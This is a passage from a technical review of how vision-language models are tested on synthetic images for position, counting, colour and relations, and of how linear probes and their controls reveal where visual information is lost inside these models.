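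For sheen, the larger model's accuracy ranged from 45% towards the corners to 81% near the centre. This pattern suggests that position affects accuracy, since high scores would not cluster around the centre by chance. The range alone is weak evidence. If only the matte and glossy objects counted for this question, each cell had 48 images, and 81 cells with the same true accuracy of 64% would range from about 47% to 81% by chance. Molmo's accuracy on sheen was also higher towards the centre.

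#### Comparison with people

Rizzoli and colleagues compared the models with people on one task, saying where a yellow star was. They used all 81 positions and collected eight answers for each image from online workers, 91 of whom passed quality control. People were right 73% of the time, more often than any of the models.

People's answers differed from the answer key on more than a quarter of these simple images, mostly because of the word "center". The key counts the middle three of the nine columns as the centre, but most people used "center" only for the middle column and called the columns beside it left or right. Anyone who did this consistently and made no other mistakes would score 7/9, or 78%. A model that answered exactly as people do would therefore lose marks, so 100% is not the right target for a model on this question.

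Molmo also treated only a narrow area as the centre, which Rizzoli and colleagues think may come from position labels that people wrote for its training data. Qwen2-VL's boundaries were closer to the answer key. Both models scored about 60%, but they rarely confused left with right or top with bottom, so they could identify position to some extent. CLIP labelled most cells "top left" and scored close to chance.

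#### Relations between objects

For relative position, Rizzoli and colleagues placed a yellow star and a yellow triangle in every possible pair of cells and offered eight answers. Four, such as "directly left", were for objects in the same row or column, and four, such as "above left", were for diagonal arrangements. Qwen2-VL did best, at 46%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

That baseline is too low for this set. For any cell on the grid, 16 of the other 80 cells share its row or column and 64 do not, so each diagonal answer is correct for 20% of the images and each "directly" answer for 5%. Always answering "above left" would score 20%, which is what CLIP scored. CLIP's F1 of 33% for "above left" and 0% for every other answer also fits that pattern. Molmo and the smaller LLaVA-NeXT did barely better, at 24%.

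The answer key is also strict. If a square is eight columns to the left of a circle and one row higher, the correct answer is "above left", though many people would probably say "left". Without human results on this task, it is hard to tell how many of the models' errors people would also make.

The relative size test has a similar problem, because a model that always answers "same" scores 50%. The objects were a star and a triangle, each either regular or half as wide and high, so the two were the same size in half of the images. CLIP almost always answered "same" and scored 49%, and the paper counts it as one of two models that beat random guessing. Qwen2-VL scored only slightly higher, at 54%, but its F1 scores of 57% for "smaller", 47% for "same" and 61% for "larger" show that it was responding to the sizes. The other three models never correctly answered "same".

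When asked which of two objects was closer to a third, Qwen2-VL was right 83% of the time and Molmo 76%. The two LLaVA-NeXT models were close to chance. Their F1 scores for the triangle were 14% and 10%, although both could name a triangle almost perfectly when it was the only object. This suggests that a model can recognise a shape but still fail to relate it to others.

### Raising the difficulty in steps

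A model may count three circles correctly and fail at twelve, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show where it starts to fail. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) adapts the method of eye examinations, where each line of letters is smaller than the last. It uses chess and poker scenes rendered with 3D software and increases one source of difficulty at a time, such as the number of pieces, the blur or the distance of the camera.

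GPT-4.1 gave the correct number of chess pieces in 94% of images with 1 to 4 pieces, 75% with 5 to 9, and 54% with 10 to 21. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 75%, 61% and 27% for the same ranges. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, was right half the time with 1 to 4 pieces and 7% of the time with 10 or more. An average over all the images would depend mostly on how many crowded boards the tester included.

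On crowded boards, GPT-4.1 tended to count slightly too many chess pieces. It almost always counted too few playing cards, and with 10 to 15 cards it was short by more than one on average. A general weakness in counting doesn't easily explain why the direction of the error changed with the type of object. Arnould and colleagues suggest that the undercounting may be partly due to the way the cards are split across the table.

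They also asked where a single piece stood on a 4 × 4 board. GPT-4.1-mini was right 98% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 29%. Llama often named rows and columns that the board did not have, probably because chessboards normally have eight of each. Tests that use deliberately atypical images can measure this kind of error directly.

Adding pieces also crowds the board, so the fall in accuracy could come from either the higher count or the crowding. A tester could find out which by keeping the number of pieces fixed and moving them closer together.

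### Asking the same question in many ways

Fixed wording makes results comparable, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer a differently worded question the same way. Araújo and colleagues tested this with their Scrapbook framework, which generates many phrasings from templates, including some that few people would use, such as "here, bicycles, are there any?". It presents every question in four forms: on its own, with a condition such as "answer with the object shape, when applicable", with a request for a short answer, and with a list of options.

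They tested three small open models, MobileVLM-V2, MiniGPT-4 and TinyGPT-V, on pictures made by pasting objects from photographs onto other photographs. Under their strictest scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers all four forms of a question correctly. MiniGPT-4 scored 64%, TinyGPT-V 11% and MobileVLM-V2 10%. This scoring gives lower numbers than ordinary accuracy. A model that answered each form correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would score 41%.

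MobileVLM-V2's main problem was inconsistency. On 73% of the questions, it gave plausible but conflicting answers to different forms of the same question, such as "yes" to one and "no" to another. MiniGPT-4 did this on 17% of the questions. If the tester had used only one form, many of MobileVLM-V2's answers would have looked correct. The result would also have depended on the form, because MobileVLM-V2 did best with a list of options, while MiniGPT-4 did worse with a list.

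TinyGPT-V tended to answer "yes". It correctly confirmed that an object was in the picture more than 75% of the time for every object tested, but did worse than chance when the object was absent. A test set in which the right answer is usually "yes" would overstate such a model's accuracy, so testers need as many questions about absent objects as about present ones.

For questions about position, they also need a third kind, in which the object is present but somewhere else. MiniGPT-4's answers about whether there was a bicycle on the right show why:

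| What the image contained | Correct answer | MiniGPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle on the right | Yes | 39 of 39 |
| No bicycle | No | 339 of 354 |
| A bicycle elsewhere | No | 0 of 111 |

The words "on the right" had no effect on the model's answers, which depended only on whether the image contained a bicycle. Its overall accuracy was still 75%, and it would have been 96% on the first two rows alone.

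Araújo and colleagues also asked questions with a false assumption, such as whether the circle is blue when there is no circle. None of the three models got credit for any of the 66,285 questions of this kind about the pasted photographs. The strict scoring contributed to this, because a model had to recognise the false assumption in all four forms of a question, and only the list of options mentioned "not applicable".

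### "Vision language models are blind"

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, the best-known test of this kind, which is modelled on eye examinations. Its seven tasks use simple line drawings, and one of them uses both circles and pentagons. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four leading models of the time.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
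|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the points where two lines cross | 33 | 42 | 67 | 43 | 75 |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50 | 76 | 94 | 86 | 91 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6 | 74 | 83 | 72 | 88 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20 | 41 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20 | 20 | 24 | 2 | 78 |
| Count nested squares | 25 | 56 | 87 | 65 | 92 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5 | 40 | 39 | 36 | 74 |
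| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33 | 53 | 53 | 31 | 58 |
| Average | 24 | 50 | 58 | 46 | 78 |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%. GPT-4o had beaten Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks of charts, documents and expert knowledge, but it did worse than Gemini on these controlled images, so those benchmarks did not reveal a weakness in basic perception. Models designed to reason at length before answering did no better than ordinary ones.

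The word "blind" overstates the result. The same models could read the words and could count circles that were far apart. They failed when shapes touched, overlapped or lay close together, and most improved when the testers added space between the shapes. With more space, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose by 63 percentage points. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) found the same pattern with tests designed for patients. Three VLMs matched people at naming separate letters and shapes, but their accuracy fell considerably when the letters and shapes overlapped. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also trained linear probes on two small open models, and the results suggest that the image encoders had the information needed for at least two of the tasks.

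These scores are for models from 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for the leading models of 2026. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026). *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence about newer models, using different tasks. GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65% on its three broad categories, and the later GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 66% to 84%. Newer models had improved but still made many errors on these questions, which were chosen to expose their weaknesses. These results don't show how the models would do on BlindTest's seven tasks.

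### Whether toy images are a fair test

VLMs learn largely from photographs and other images on the web. A yellow star on a black background is unlike most of these, so a model might fail on it but do well on ordinary pictures. Scrapbook's results give some support to this concern. MiniGPT-4 scored 64% with photographed objects on photographic backgrounds and 67% with the same kinds of objects on plain backgrounds, but only 19% with coloured shapes. The shapes may have caused the low score, since plain backgrounds alone did not lower it. However, the questions also differed, and many in the shape set were about colours and shape names.

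The main reply is that simple images isolate causes. Molmo named the shape correctly in almost every CIVET image, but the position in only 62% of them. If the drawing style had caused the position errors, it should have lowered accuracy on shape too. Ordinary photographs would not support this argument, because questions about shape and position would usually be about different pictures, with different objects and amounts of clutter.

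Simple images can also make a model look better than it is. Rizzoli and colleagues repeated part of their test with a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant cut out of photographs. Molmo, which had scored almost perfectly on drawn shapes, identified the animal in only 70% of images. On absolute position, the four generative models scored 37–53% with the animals and 42–62% with the shapes, so more realistic objects did not improve the results. This evidence is limited because the researchers used a single cut-out of each animal and chose the three species that CLIP classified best.

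Arnould and colleagues compared their rendered chess scenes with 80 real images of the same arrangements, which had one to eight pieces. For six of the eight models, the average count for each number of pieces had a correlation above 0.99 between the rendered and real images. The correlation was weaker for the two Gemma models. A high correlation does not mean that accuracy was the same, because a model that counted perfectly in rendered scenes and always counted one piece too many in real ones would have a correlation of 1 but accuracies of 100% and 0%.

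Defenders of simple images can argue that failure on a well-designed test identifies what the model got wrong, and that a model that can't tell left from right for two plain shapes lacks a general grasp of "left of". But this failure doesn't predict how often the model will fail on photographs, where familiar scenes may supply the answer. Critics can argue that scores on drawings, high or low, don't automatically transfer to photographs. A high score on photographs doesn't show that the model knows the concept either, because it may have relied on the scene. A tester who needs to know how a model performs on photographs can use matched ones, like those in What'sUp.

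## Reading concepts from a model's internal activations

A linear probe can help show whether the larger LLaVA-NeXT missed cyan altogether or only misnamed it. Colour is decodable if the probe can predict the colours of objects in new images from the model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes one activation vector h, with d entries, and gives a probability for each of k possible values of a concept:

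p = softmax(Ah + b)

A is a k × d grid of weights with one row for each value, and b holds one constant for each value. To score each colour, the probe multiplies that colour's row by h entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the colour's constant. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1. Scores of 2 for red, 0.5 for green and 0 for blue become 74%, 16% and 10%.

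With six colours and vectors of 1,152 numbers, the probe has 6,918 adjustable numbers, while a typical generative VLM has billions. Each row of A is also a direction in activation space, so the "red" row is one candidate for a concept vector.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the VLM, so that training the probe cannot change it.
2. Run the images through the VLM and save the activations at one named stage, such as the output of the vision encoder, the output of the connector or a particular layer of the language model.
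3. Reduce the activations for each image to one vector, usually by averaging over all patches or tokens. This step is called pooling.
4. Train the probe on some of the images, using their known colours as labels.
5. Test it on the rest. If the same object appears in several images, they should all go into training or all go into the test.

Averaging the patch vectors preserves information about colour better than information about position. Suppose, as a simplification, that each patch's vector is the sum of a content part, for what the patch shows, and a location part, for where it is. The average vector is then the average content plus the average location, which is the same for every image. If a red square and a blue circle swapped places, the average would not change, so no probe could recover from it which shape was on the left. Real encoders mix content and location in more complicated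 ways, so some information about the arrangement can remain after averaging. A probe that takes each patch's vector as a separate input avoids this loss, but it usually has more weights to train.

### Why probes need controls

A probe can fit its training images perfectly even when the labels are meaningless. Suppose a tester has 80 images, each represented by a vector h of 1,152 activations, and labels each one "red" or "not red" by tossing a coin. The probe needs weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b equal to 1 for every image labelled "red" and −1 for every other image. This gives 80 equations with 1,153 unknowns. If the 80 points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), a solution exists for all 2⁸⁰ possible labellings. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations encode colour.

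Testing on new images exposes this kind of overfitting, because a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss should then be right only half the time. It does not expose memorised labels for things that appear in both the training and the test images, such as a particular red mug, because the probe can learn to recognise the mug and reproduce its label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this problem using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 options. In the control task, every distinct word received a random label from the same options and kept it wherever it occurred. A probe could do well only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the difference:

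selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 percentage points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe was far better at memorising. Cutting its extra layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

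Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which would help on both tasks.

Images have no exact equivalent of a word, but a tester can treat each kind of object as one. In the set of 432 drawings described earlier, the six colours, four shapes and two sizes make 48 kinds of object. The program would give each kind a random colour label, keep that label at every position, and test the probe at positions it had not seen. A linear probe may well memorise 48 labels, so a set this small could give low selectivity even for a model that encodes colour clearly. Adding more kinds of object would help. Another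 option is to train the probe on some shapes and test it on others, which also tests stability.

Low selectivity does not prove that a concept is missing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it means only that the tester cannot tell whether the probe exploited irrelevant features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure because control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations, some of which make the word easier to identify. The paper's proposed method scored 74% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

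Testers can also design a control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined probes that might have relied on how far along a chain of reasoning each activation was. One of its controls shuffled the labels only among activations from the same point in the chain. Similarly, if most red objects in an image set are on the left, a tester can shuffle the colour labels among images whose objects are in the same place. The shuffled labels match position as well as before but no longer match the colours. If the real probe does better than this control, it must be using something besides position.

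For a numerical property, such as an object's horizontal coordinate, the tester compares errors instead of accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) divides the probe's error by the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values and subtracts the result from 1. An error of 10 pixels against a control error of 80 gives a score of 0.875, and a probe with the same error as its control scores 0.

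Another common control uses an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. It matters especially for colour, because colour is already present in the pixels. A red square on a grey background makes the average pixel redder, and a network with random weights may pass on enough of that difference for a probe to detect. If the probe scored 95% on the trained model and 90% on the untrained one, training would have made colour only slightly easier to decode. Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as a complement to such baselines, since it addresses a different problem.

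### "Response Wide Shut?"

Chandhok and colleagues used probes to find out at which stage VLMs lose visual information. They tested whether seven models could name common objects, name dog breeds and bird species, count one to four objects, and say whether one object was above, below, to the left or to the right of another, but they did not test colour.

They trained linear probes on averaged activations from the vision encoder, the connector and the output of the language model. They also asked the model each question with a list of options and matched its written reply to the closest option. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NEXT as percentages.

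| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects in photographs | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Bird species | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Counting, 1–4 objects | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Spatial relations | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

The connector preserved almost everything that probes could recover from the encoder, and the large drops in accuracy came afterwards. For breeds and species, accuracy fell by more than half between the connector and the language model's output. CLIP, which has no language model, showed a similar gap on counting. A probe on its image encoder gave the right number 93.5% of the time, while ranking captions such as "There are two cats" did so only 49.0% of the time.

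For LLaVA-NEXT, the probe on the language model's output did little or no better than the written answers, so the model's errors were not just a matter of wording. For InstructBLIP, the probe on the output scored 95.0% on common objects in photographs, while the written answers scored 70.0%. The information therefore reached the end of the network but often did not appear in the reply.

Chandhok and colleagues attribute the losses to the data used to train the connector and language model together. Only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's 665,000-item training set were about dog breeds. A larger language model helped, but the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NEXT still named 49.4% of breeds correctly, compared with 86.9% for a probe on its connector. The explanation about training data is plausible but untested, because they did not retrain a model with more breed examples.

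Their control was weaker than the one Hewitt and Liang proposed. They shuffled the labels across images, so the labels followed no rule that could carry over to a new image. A probe should therefore score close to chance on new images, however good it is at memorising. On the counting task, where chance was 25%, the control probes scored 23.8% at the encoder, 25.7% at the connector and 9.0% at the language model's output. These low scores make it unlikely that test images had leaked into the training set, but they don't measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

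Selectivity is also misleading here because of the control scores. It is 70.6 points for the encoder and 72.2 for the language model's output, even though the output probe was 13 points less accurate. The output's selectivity is higher only because its control score was 9.0%, which is much lower than chance and probably reflects some quirk of the test set. It is therefore safer to report both the probe and control accuracies than selectivity alone.

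Chandhok and colleagues also altered photographs to test whether models rely more on shape or on texture. Reducing a photograph to its outlines lowered LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy at naming objects in its written answers from 67.5% to 52.4%. Cutting the photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the pieces lowered it only to 65.2%. The encoder probe showed the same pattern. They conclude that VLMs depend more on texture than on shape. But outlines remove colour as well as texture, and a single piece of a shuffled photograph can still contain a recognisable wheel or ear, so the experiment does not cleanly separate texture from shape.

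#### The different pattern for spatial questions

On spatial questions, the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 were more accurate than the probes on their encoders and connectors. The smaller version answered 63.0% correctly and the larger one 74.0%, while the probes scored between 49% and 51%. The pattern did not hold for LLaVA-NEXT, which answered only 37.6% correctly.

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder loses information about spatial arrangement and that LLaVA-1.5's language model makes up for some of the loss. They point out that about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data was about spatial arrangement, compared with about 26% of LLaVA-NEXT's and 0.2% of the encoder's training data.

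The second half of that conclusion cannot be right as it stands, because LLaVA-1.5's language model receives all its information about an image through the connector and cannot restore what the connector loses. Guessing from the text does not explain the scores, since the language model Vicuna scored 25.6%, about the same as chance, when given the questions without the images. The larger LLaVA-1.5 was right 74% of the time, so its connector's output must have contained enough information for that accuracy, even though the probe on that output recovered only 49%.

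Averaging may be one reason for the shortfall. Another may be that LLaVA's encoder and connector process the image without the question. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat is also a picture of a cat to the right of a dog, so the right answer depends on which animal the question names first. A probe that could distinguish horizontal from vertical arrangements but had to guess the order would score 50%, which is close to what the probes scored. Only a breakdown of their errors could confirm this explanation. A fairer test would fix the order in advance, for example by always asking where the red square is relative to the blue circle.

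### When a better probe finds what a simpler one missed

The study of 3D reasoning in which Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images also tested how much a negative probing result depends on the probe. Its hardest counting task uses objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, shown from two opposite sides. The model must count the blocks of each of 12 colours, and an answer is correct only if all 12 counts are right. People scored 93.3%, the best of 16 VLMs scored 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%.

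Results from the first probes suggested that the vision encoders were the source of the errors. These linear probes read the average of all the patches in each view and were trained on about 80 objects. None recovered the full set of counts for more than 3.5% of objects. The researchers then generated 800 more objects for training and built two probes that could read individual patches. One used attention to choose which patches to combine. The other estimated how much each patch contributed to the count for each colour and added up the results. The table shows the percentage of objects for which probes reading the vision encoder's activations got every count right.

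| Method | Training objects | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on averaged patches | about 80 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Linear probe on averaged patches | 900 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Attention probe on separate patches | 800 | 61.7 | 44.7 |
| Sum of estimates for each patch | 800 | 77.0 | 37.3 |
| The VLM's own answer | – | 3.0 | 4.0 |

More data helped even when the probe still read only the averages. With 80 objects and more than a thousand numbers per object, many settings of the probe fit the training data, and most of them fail on new objects. Having so many more dimensions than objects makes training accuracy meaningless, and it can also make test accuracy too low. The attention probe's score on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 14.7% with 200 objects to 42.0% with 400 and 61.7% with 800. The score was still rising at 800 objects, so even the higher figures are not an upper limit.

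The information also reached the language model. The attention probe scored 65.0% at Qwen3.5-27B's connector. The researchers then froze the encoder and connector and fine-tuned the language model on 800 examples of the task. Its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, so the frozen visual features contained enough information to count the blocks on at least that share of the objects.

The attention probe and the summing probe are small neural networks, not linear probes, so they may do part of the counting themselves. If they do, the result doesn't show that the encoder represents "three red blocks" as such. These probes are still a reasonable test of whether the language model receives the information it needs to count, since it is a much larger network and could do the same computation. The linear probe's 21.0% is more relevant to whether the encoder represents the number in a simple form.

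Counting was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 52.4% of objects. For most of the rest, its only error was reporting one gold block as yellow, and treating gold and yellow as the same colour raised its score to 89.8%.

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. The probe may have had too little training data, or averaging may have removed the relevant information. The concept may be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the tester may have probed the wrong layer. The same study found almost no trace of symmetry with its averaged probes, but it did not try the stronger probes on that task, so the activations may still encode symmetry.

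### Where the number gets lost

If the visual information reaches the language model, counting errors must arise somewhere inside that model. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to find where. They asked models to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards, with white stones as distractors.

In the first experiment, a small VLM trained from scratch learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training images showed no more than 49 black stones. It then counted perfectly up to 49 stones and was never right for 50 to 99. Its wrong answers tended to be 49, small numbers such as 5 and 6, or nothing at all, rather than numbers close to the true count.

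The probe in this experiment did not predict the total. It looked at one visual token at a time and decided whether that position held a black stone, and Pang and colleagues added up the decisions:

N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z_L)

Here z_i is the activation vector for position i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there and 0 if not. The probe's training used only boards with at most 49 stones, but the sum stayed correct for up to 120 stones, far beyond the point where the model's own answers became wrong.

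Two further experiments tested how the small model used this information. In the first, the researchers hid one to five of the vectors that the probe had identified as stones, on boards within the training range. The model's answer fell by exactly the number hidden, so its counts depended on the vectors that the probe read. In the second, they trained the model to detect whether a board had as many stones as a line of text had characters. It was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, against 50% for guessing, although it could not give those numbers as answers.

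Pang and colleagues repeated the probing on Qwen3-VL-32B with 6 × 6 boards and up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy began to fall above five stones and was close to guessing above eight. The sum from the vision encoder was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probe accuracy was 99.4% at the encoder, stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model, and declined slightly over the last 20 or so. They conclude that Qwen3-VL represents the quantity and fails only when turning it into a number word.

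The evidence from Qwen3-VL supports a weaker claim. The probe shows that the model keeps track of which positions hold a black stone, but the researchers added up those positions themselves. The total can be worked out from those positions, but Qwen3-VL may never compute it, or it may compute it and then choose the wrong word. The comparison task helps distinguish these possibilities for the small model, but Qwen3-VL was studied only through probing and an analysis of its errors. A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict the total from the activations at the position where the model writes its answer.

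### Probing for colour

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared several basic concepts across eight models in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* and found that colour was the easiest to decode. They built VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts activations from any layer of 16 open VLMs and their variants. The images showed computer-drawn cubes, cylinders and spheres, and separate sets of questions covered colour, shape, size, number and material.

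The colour probes did better than the random-label controls at both the middle and the last layer of every model. Probes on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for many concepts, but those on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than the controls.

But these probes do not isolate the concepts. One question is about the colour of a small cylinder "made of the same material as the big brown thing". To answer it, a model has to find the brown object, identify its material, find a small cylinder of the same material and then identify its colour. If the probe fails, any of these steps could be the cause. Sheta and colleagues also averaged over all the input tokens, including the words of the question, and used probes with an extra layer of 512 units, so the results don't show that a linear probe would succeed.

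#### Conflicting colour cues

A second experiment adapted the Stroop test, in which people try to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Each image combined three colours, such as the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background. The prompt was deliberately ambiguous: "Describe the color in this image in one word."

The researchers used reference photographs instead of training a probe. They collected ten for each colour and recorded LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations for them. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations varied most, then measured the cosine similarity between each test image and the references along those directions. If the model encodes the background colour, an image with a blue background should be closer to the blue references than to the others.

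All three colours measurably affected LLaVA-1.5's internal activations. The background colour had the strongest effect, followed by the colour the word named and then the colour of the letters. Because the model encoded the word's meaning more strongly than the colour of its letters, a tester who wants to know how a model encodes seen colours should keep colour words out of the images.

The order may partly reflect area, since the background fills most of the picture and the letters fill only a little of it. Varying the size of the letters would test this. The experiment measured activations rather than the colour the model named, so it does not show which cue determines the answer.

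Sheta and colleagues needed several principal components to separate the colours clearly, and inferred that no single direction captures colour. This is expected for colour as a whole, because three colours that are all equally different from one another cannot lie on a single line. The value "red" could still have its own direction. Principal component analysis might not find it, because the method identifies the directions in which the reference photographs vary most, and some of that variation may have nothing to do with colour.

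### Why the studies disagree

The counting studies agree that in LLaVA-NEXT, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-VL-32B, the vision encoder supplied enough information for better answers than the model gave. They differ on what happens to that information in the language model. Chandhok and colleagues found that the count was no easier to recover from the language model's output than from its written answers, while Pang and colleagues could still detect nearly every stone close to the end of the network.

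The difference in results could come from the choice of probe. The first probe had to find the total in an average over all tokens, while the second had to find one stone in one token. Both results could hold for the same model if it represents the separate objects but never forms a reliable total. The difference could also come from the models, since LLaVA-NEXT is older and smaller than Qwen3-VL-32B. Running both probes on the same layers of one model would help separate these explanations.

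Two of the studies reached different results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chandhok and colleagues used a linear probe on the output of its language model and recovered the number of objects in 81.0% of cases, while Sheta and colleagues found results little above their controls for most concepts. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Counting up to four objects of one kind is much easier than counting objects that are "brown blocks or green metallic cylinders" to the right of another object.

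LLaVA-1.5's answers and the probes on its connector disagree about position within a single study, so a different choice of model cannot explain the disagreement. The remaining possible explanations are the averaging, the missing question and the limits of a linear probe. A tester could check the first two with drawings of a red square and a blue circle. The tester would always label the square's position relative to the circle, then compare a probe that reads the average with one that reads each patch.

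## Whether a concept keeps the same representation across contexts

A probe that reads colour from drawings of squares may detect how the model encodes red in general, or only how it encodes red squares. Checking whether the encoding is stable requires testing the probe on other objects, scenes, wordings or types of input.

### The transfer test

Suppose the concept is colour and the two contexts are squares and circles. The tester trains a linear probe for colour on squares, then measures its accuracy on new squares and on circles. A second probe, trained on circles, shows whether colour is decodable from circles at all. The tester reports how much less accurate the first probe is on circles than on new squares, and the cosine between the two probes' directions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) calls accuracy in held-out conditions "cross-condition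 generalization performance" and the agreement between directions the "parallelism score".

Suppose a model represents each object with only two activations:

| Object | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 3 | 0 |
| Green square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 3 |
| Green circle | 0 | 1 |

The squares probe learns to predict "red" when the first activation is above 2, and the circles probe learns the same rule for the second activation. Each probe is correct on every example of its own shape. But the squares probe predicts "green" for every circle, because a circle's first activation is always 0. Its accuracy falls from 100% on squares to 50% on circles, and the cosine between the two probes' directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is 0. A probe trained on both shapes could add the two activations and predict "red" when the sum is above 2. This rule is always correct,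 so a tester who mixed the shapes in training would miss that the representation of red changes with shape.

The cosine between the two directions helps explain why a probe loses accuracy in a new context. If red and green circles were at (8, 0) and (6, 0) instead, the squares probe would classify both as red and again score 50%, but the two directions would be identical. Only the threshold would be wrong, and the tester could correct it by subtracting the average activation in each context. A low cosine is easier to interpret next to a baseline. Two random directions in a space of 1,152 activations typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though the directions are 73 degrees apart.

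Testing transfer can also reveal when a probe's success is weak evidence of a linear representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a world with two hidden properties and passed a scrambled version of them through small networks. A linear probe recovered both properties almost perfectly even from an untrained network with about 100 units. When tested outside the conditions it was trained on, the probe did worse on untrained networks than on trained ones, except when the networks were very wide. Kutluozen and colleagues treat transfer as necessary but not sufficient for their strict kind of linear representation. A model may also encode a concept faithfully along a curve, in which case a linear probe would not transfer between contexts.

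### "Do vision models know that three is three?"

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) asked whether image encoders represent the change from two to three in the same way across pictures that otherwise have little in common. They used four groups of images, called visual regimes, that each show numbers in a different way: handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and drawn dots. Each regime had 100 images of each number.

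The tests covered 46 encoders, including 12 versions of CLIP and three of SigLIP, a similar model that also learns from image–text pairs. The others learned from images alone or from category labels. The tests included no language model, so the results apply at most to the first stage of a VLM.

Their definition of linearity starts with pairs of images that differ only in number. If f(x) is the encoder's vector for an image x showing two, and x′ is the same image with three, then number is linear if a single direction v satisfies

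f(x′) − f(x) = αv

for every such pair. The factor α can vary, so the steps from two to three must share a direction but not a length. A linear probe needs less than this, only a boundary with the twos on one side and the threes on the other.

Any handwritten 2 and 3 differ in more than number, so Sonthalia and colleagues matched each two with a three from the same regime, choosing the pairs that minimised the total distance between their vectors. To measure a regime's direction consistency, they computed the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the average difference vector of the other pairs, then averaged these cosines. To measure transfer, they compared the differences in one regime with the average difference from another. They used random pairs of images as the baseline.

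Consistency was above the baseline for every encoder within a regime, but in only 46.9% of cases across regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues call this combination fragmented linearity, meaning that the model has one direction for "one more" among dots and another among fingers, with no direction common to both. The table summarises the results for five of the encoders, with averages calculated from the published values.

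| Encoder | Average consistency within a regime | Transfers that beat the baseline (of 12) | Range of consistency in those transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (category labels) | 0.50 | 4 | 0.03–0.05 |
| DINOv3 (images alone) | 0.54 | 6 | 0.08–0.12 |
| MAE (images alone) | 0.58 | 2 | 0.30–0.34 |
| CLIP | 0.66 | 12 | 0.08–0.29 |
| SigLIP | 0.74 | 12 | 0.17–0.54 |

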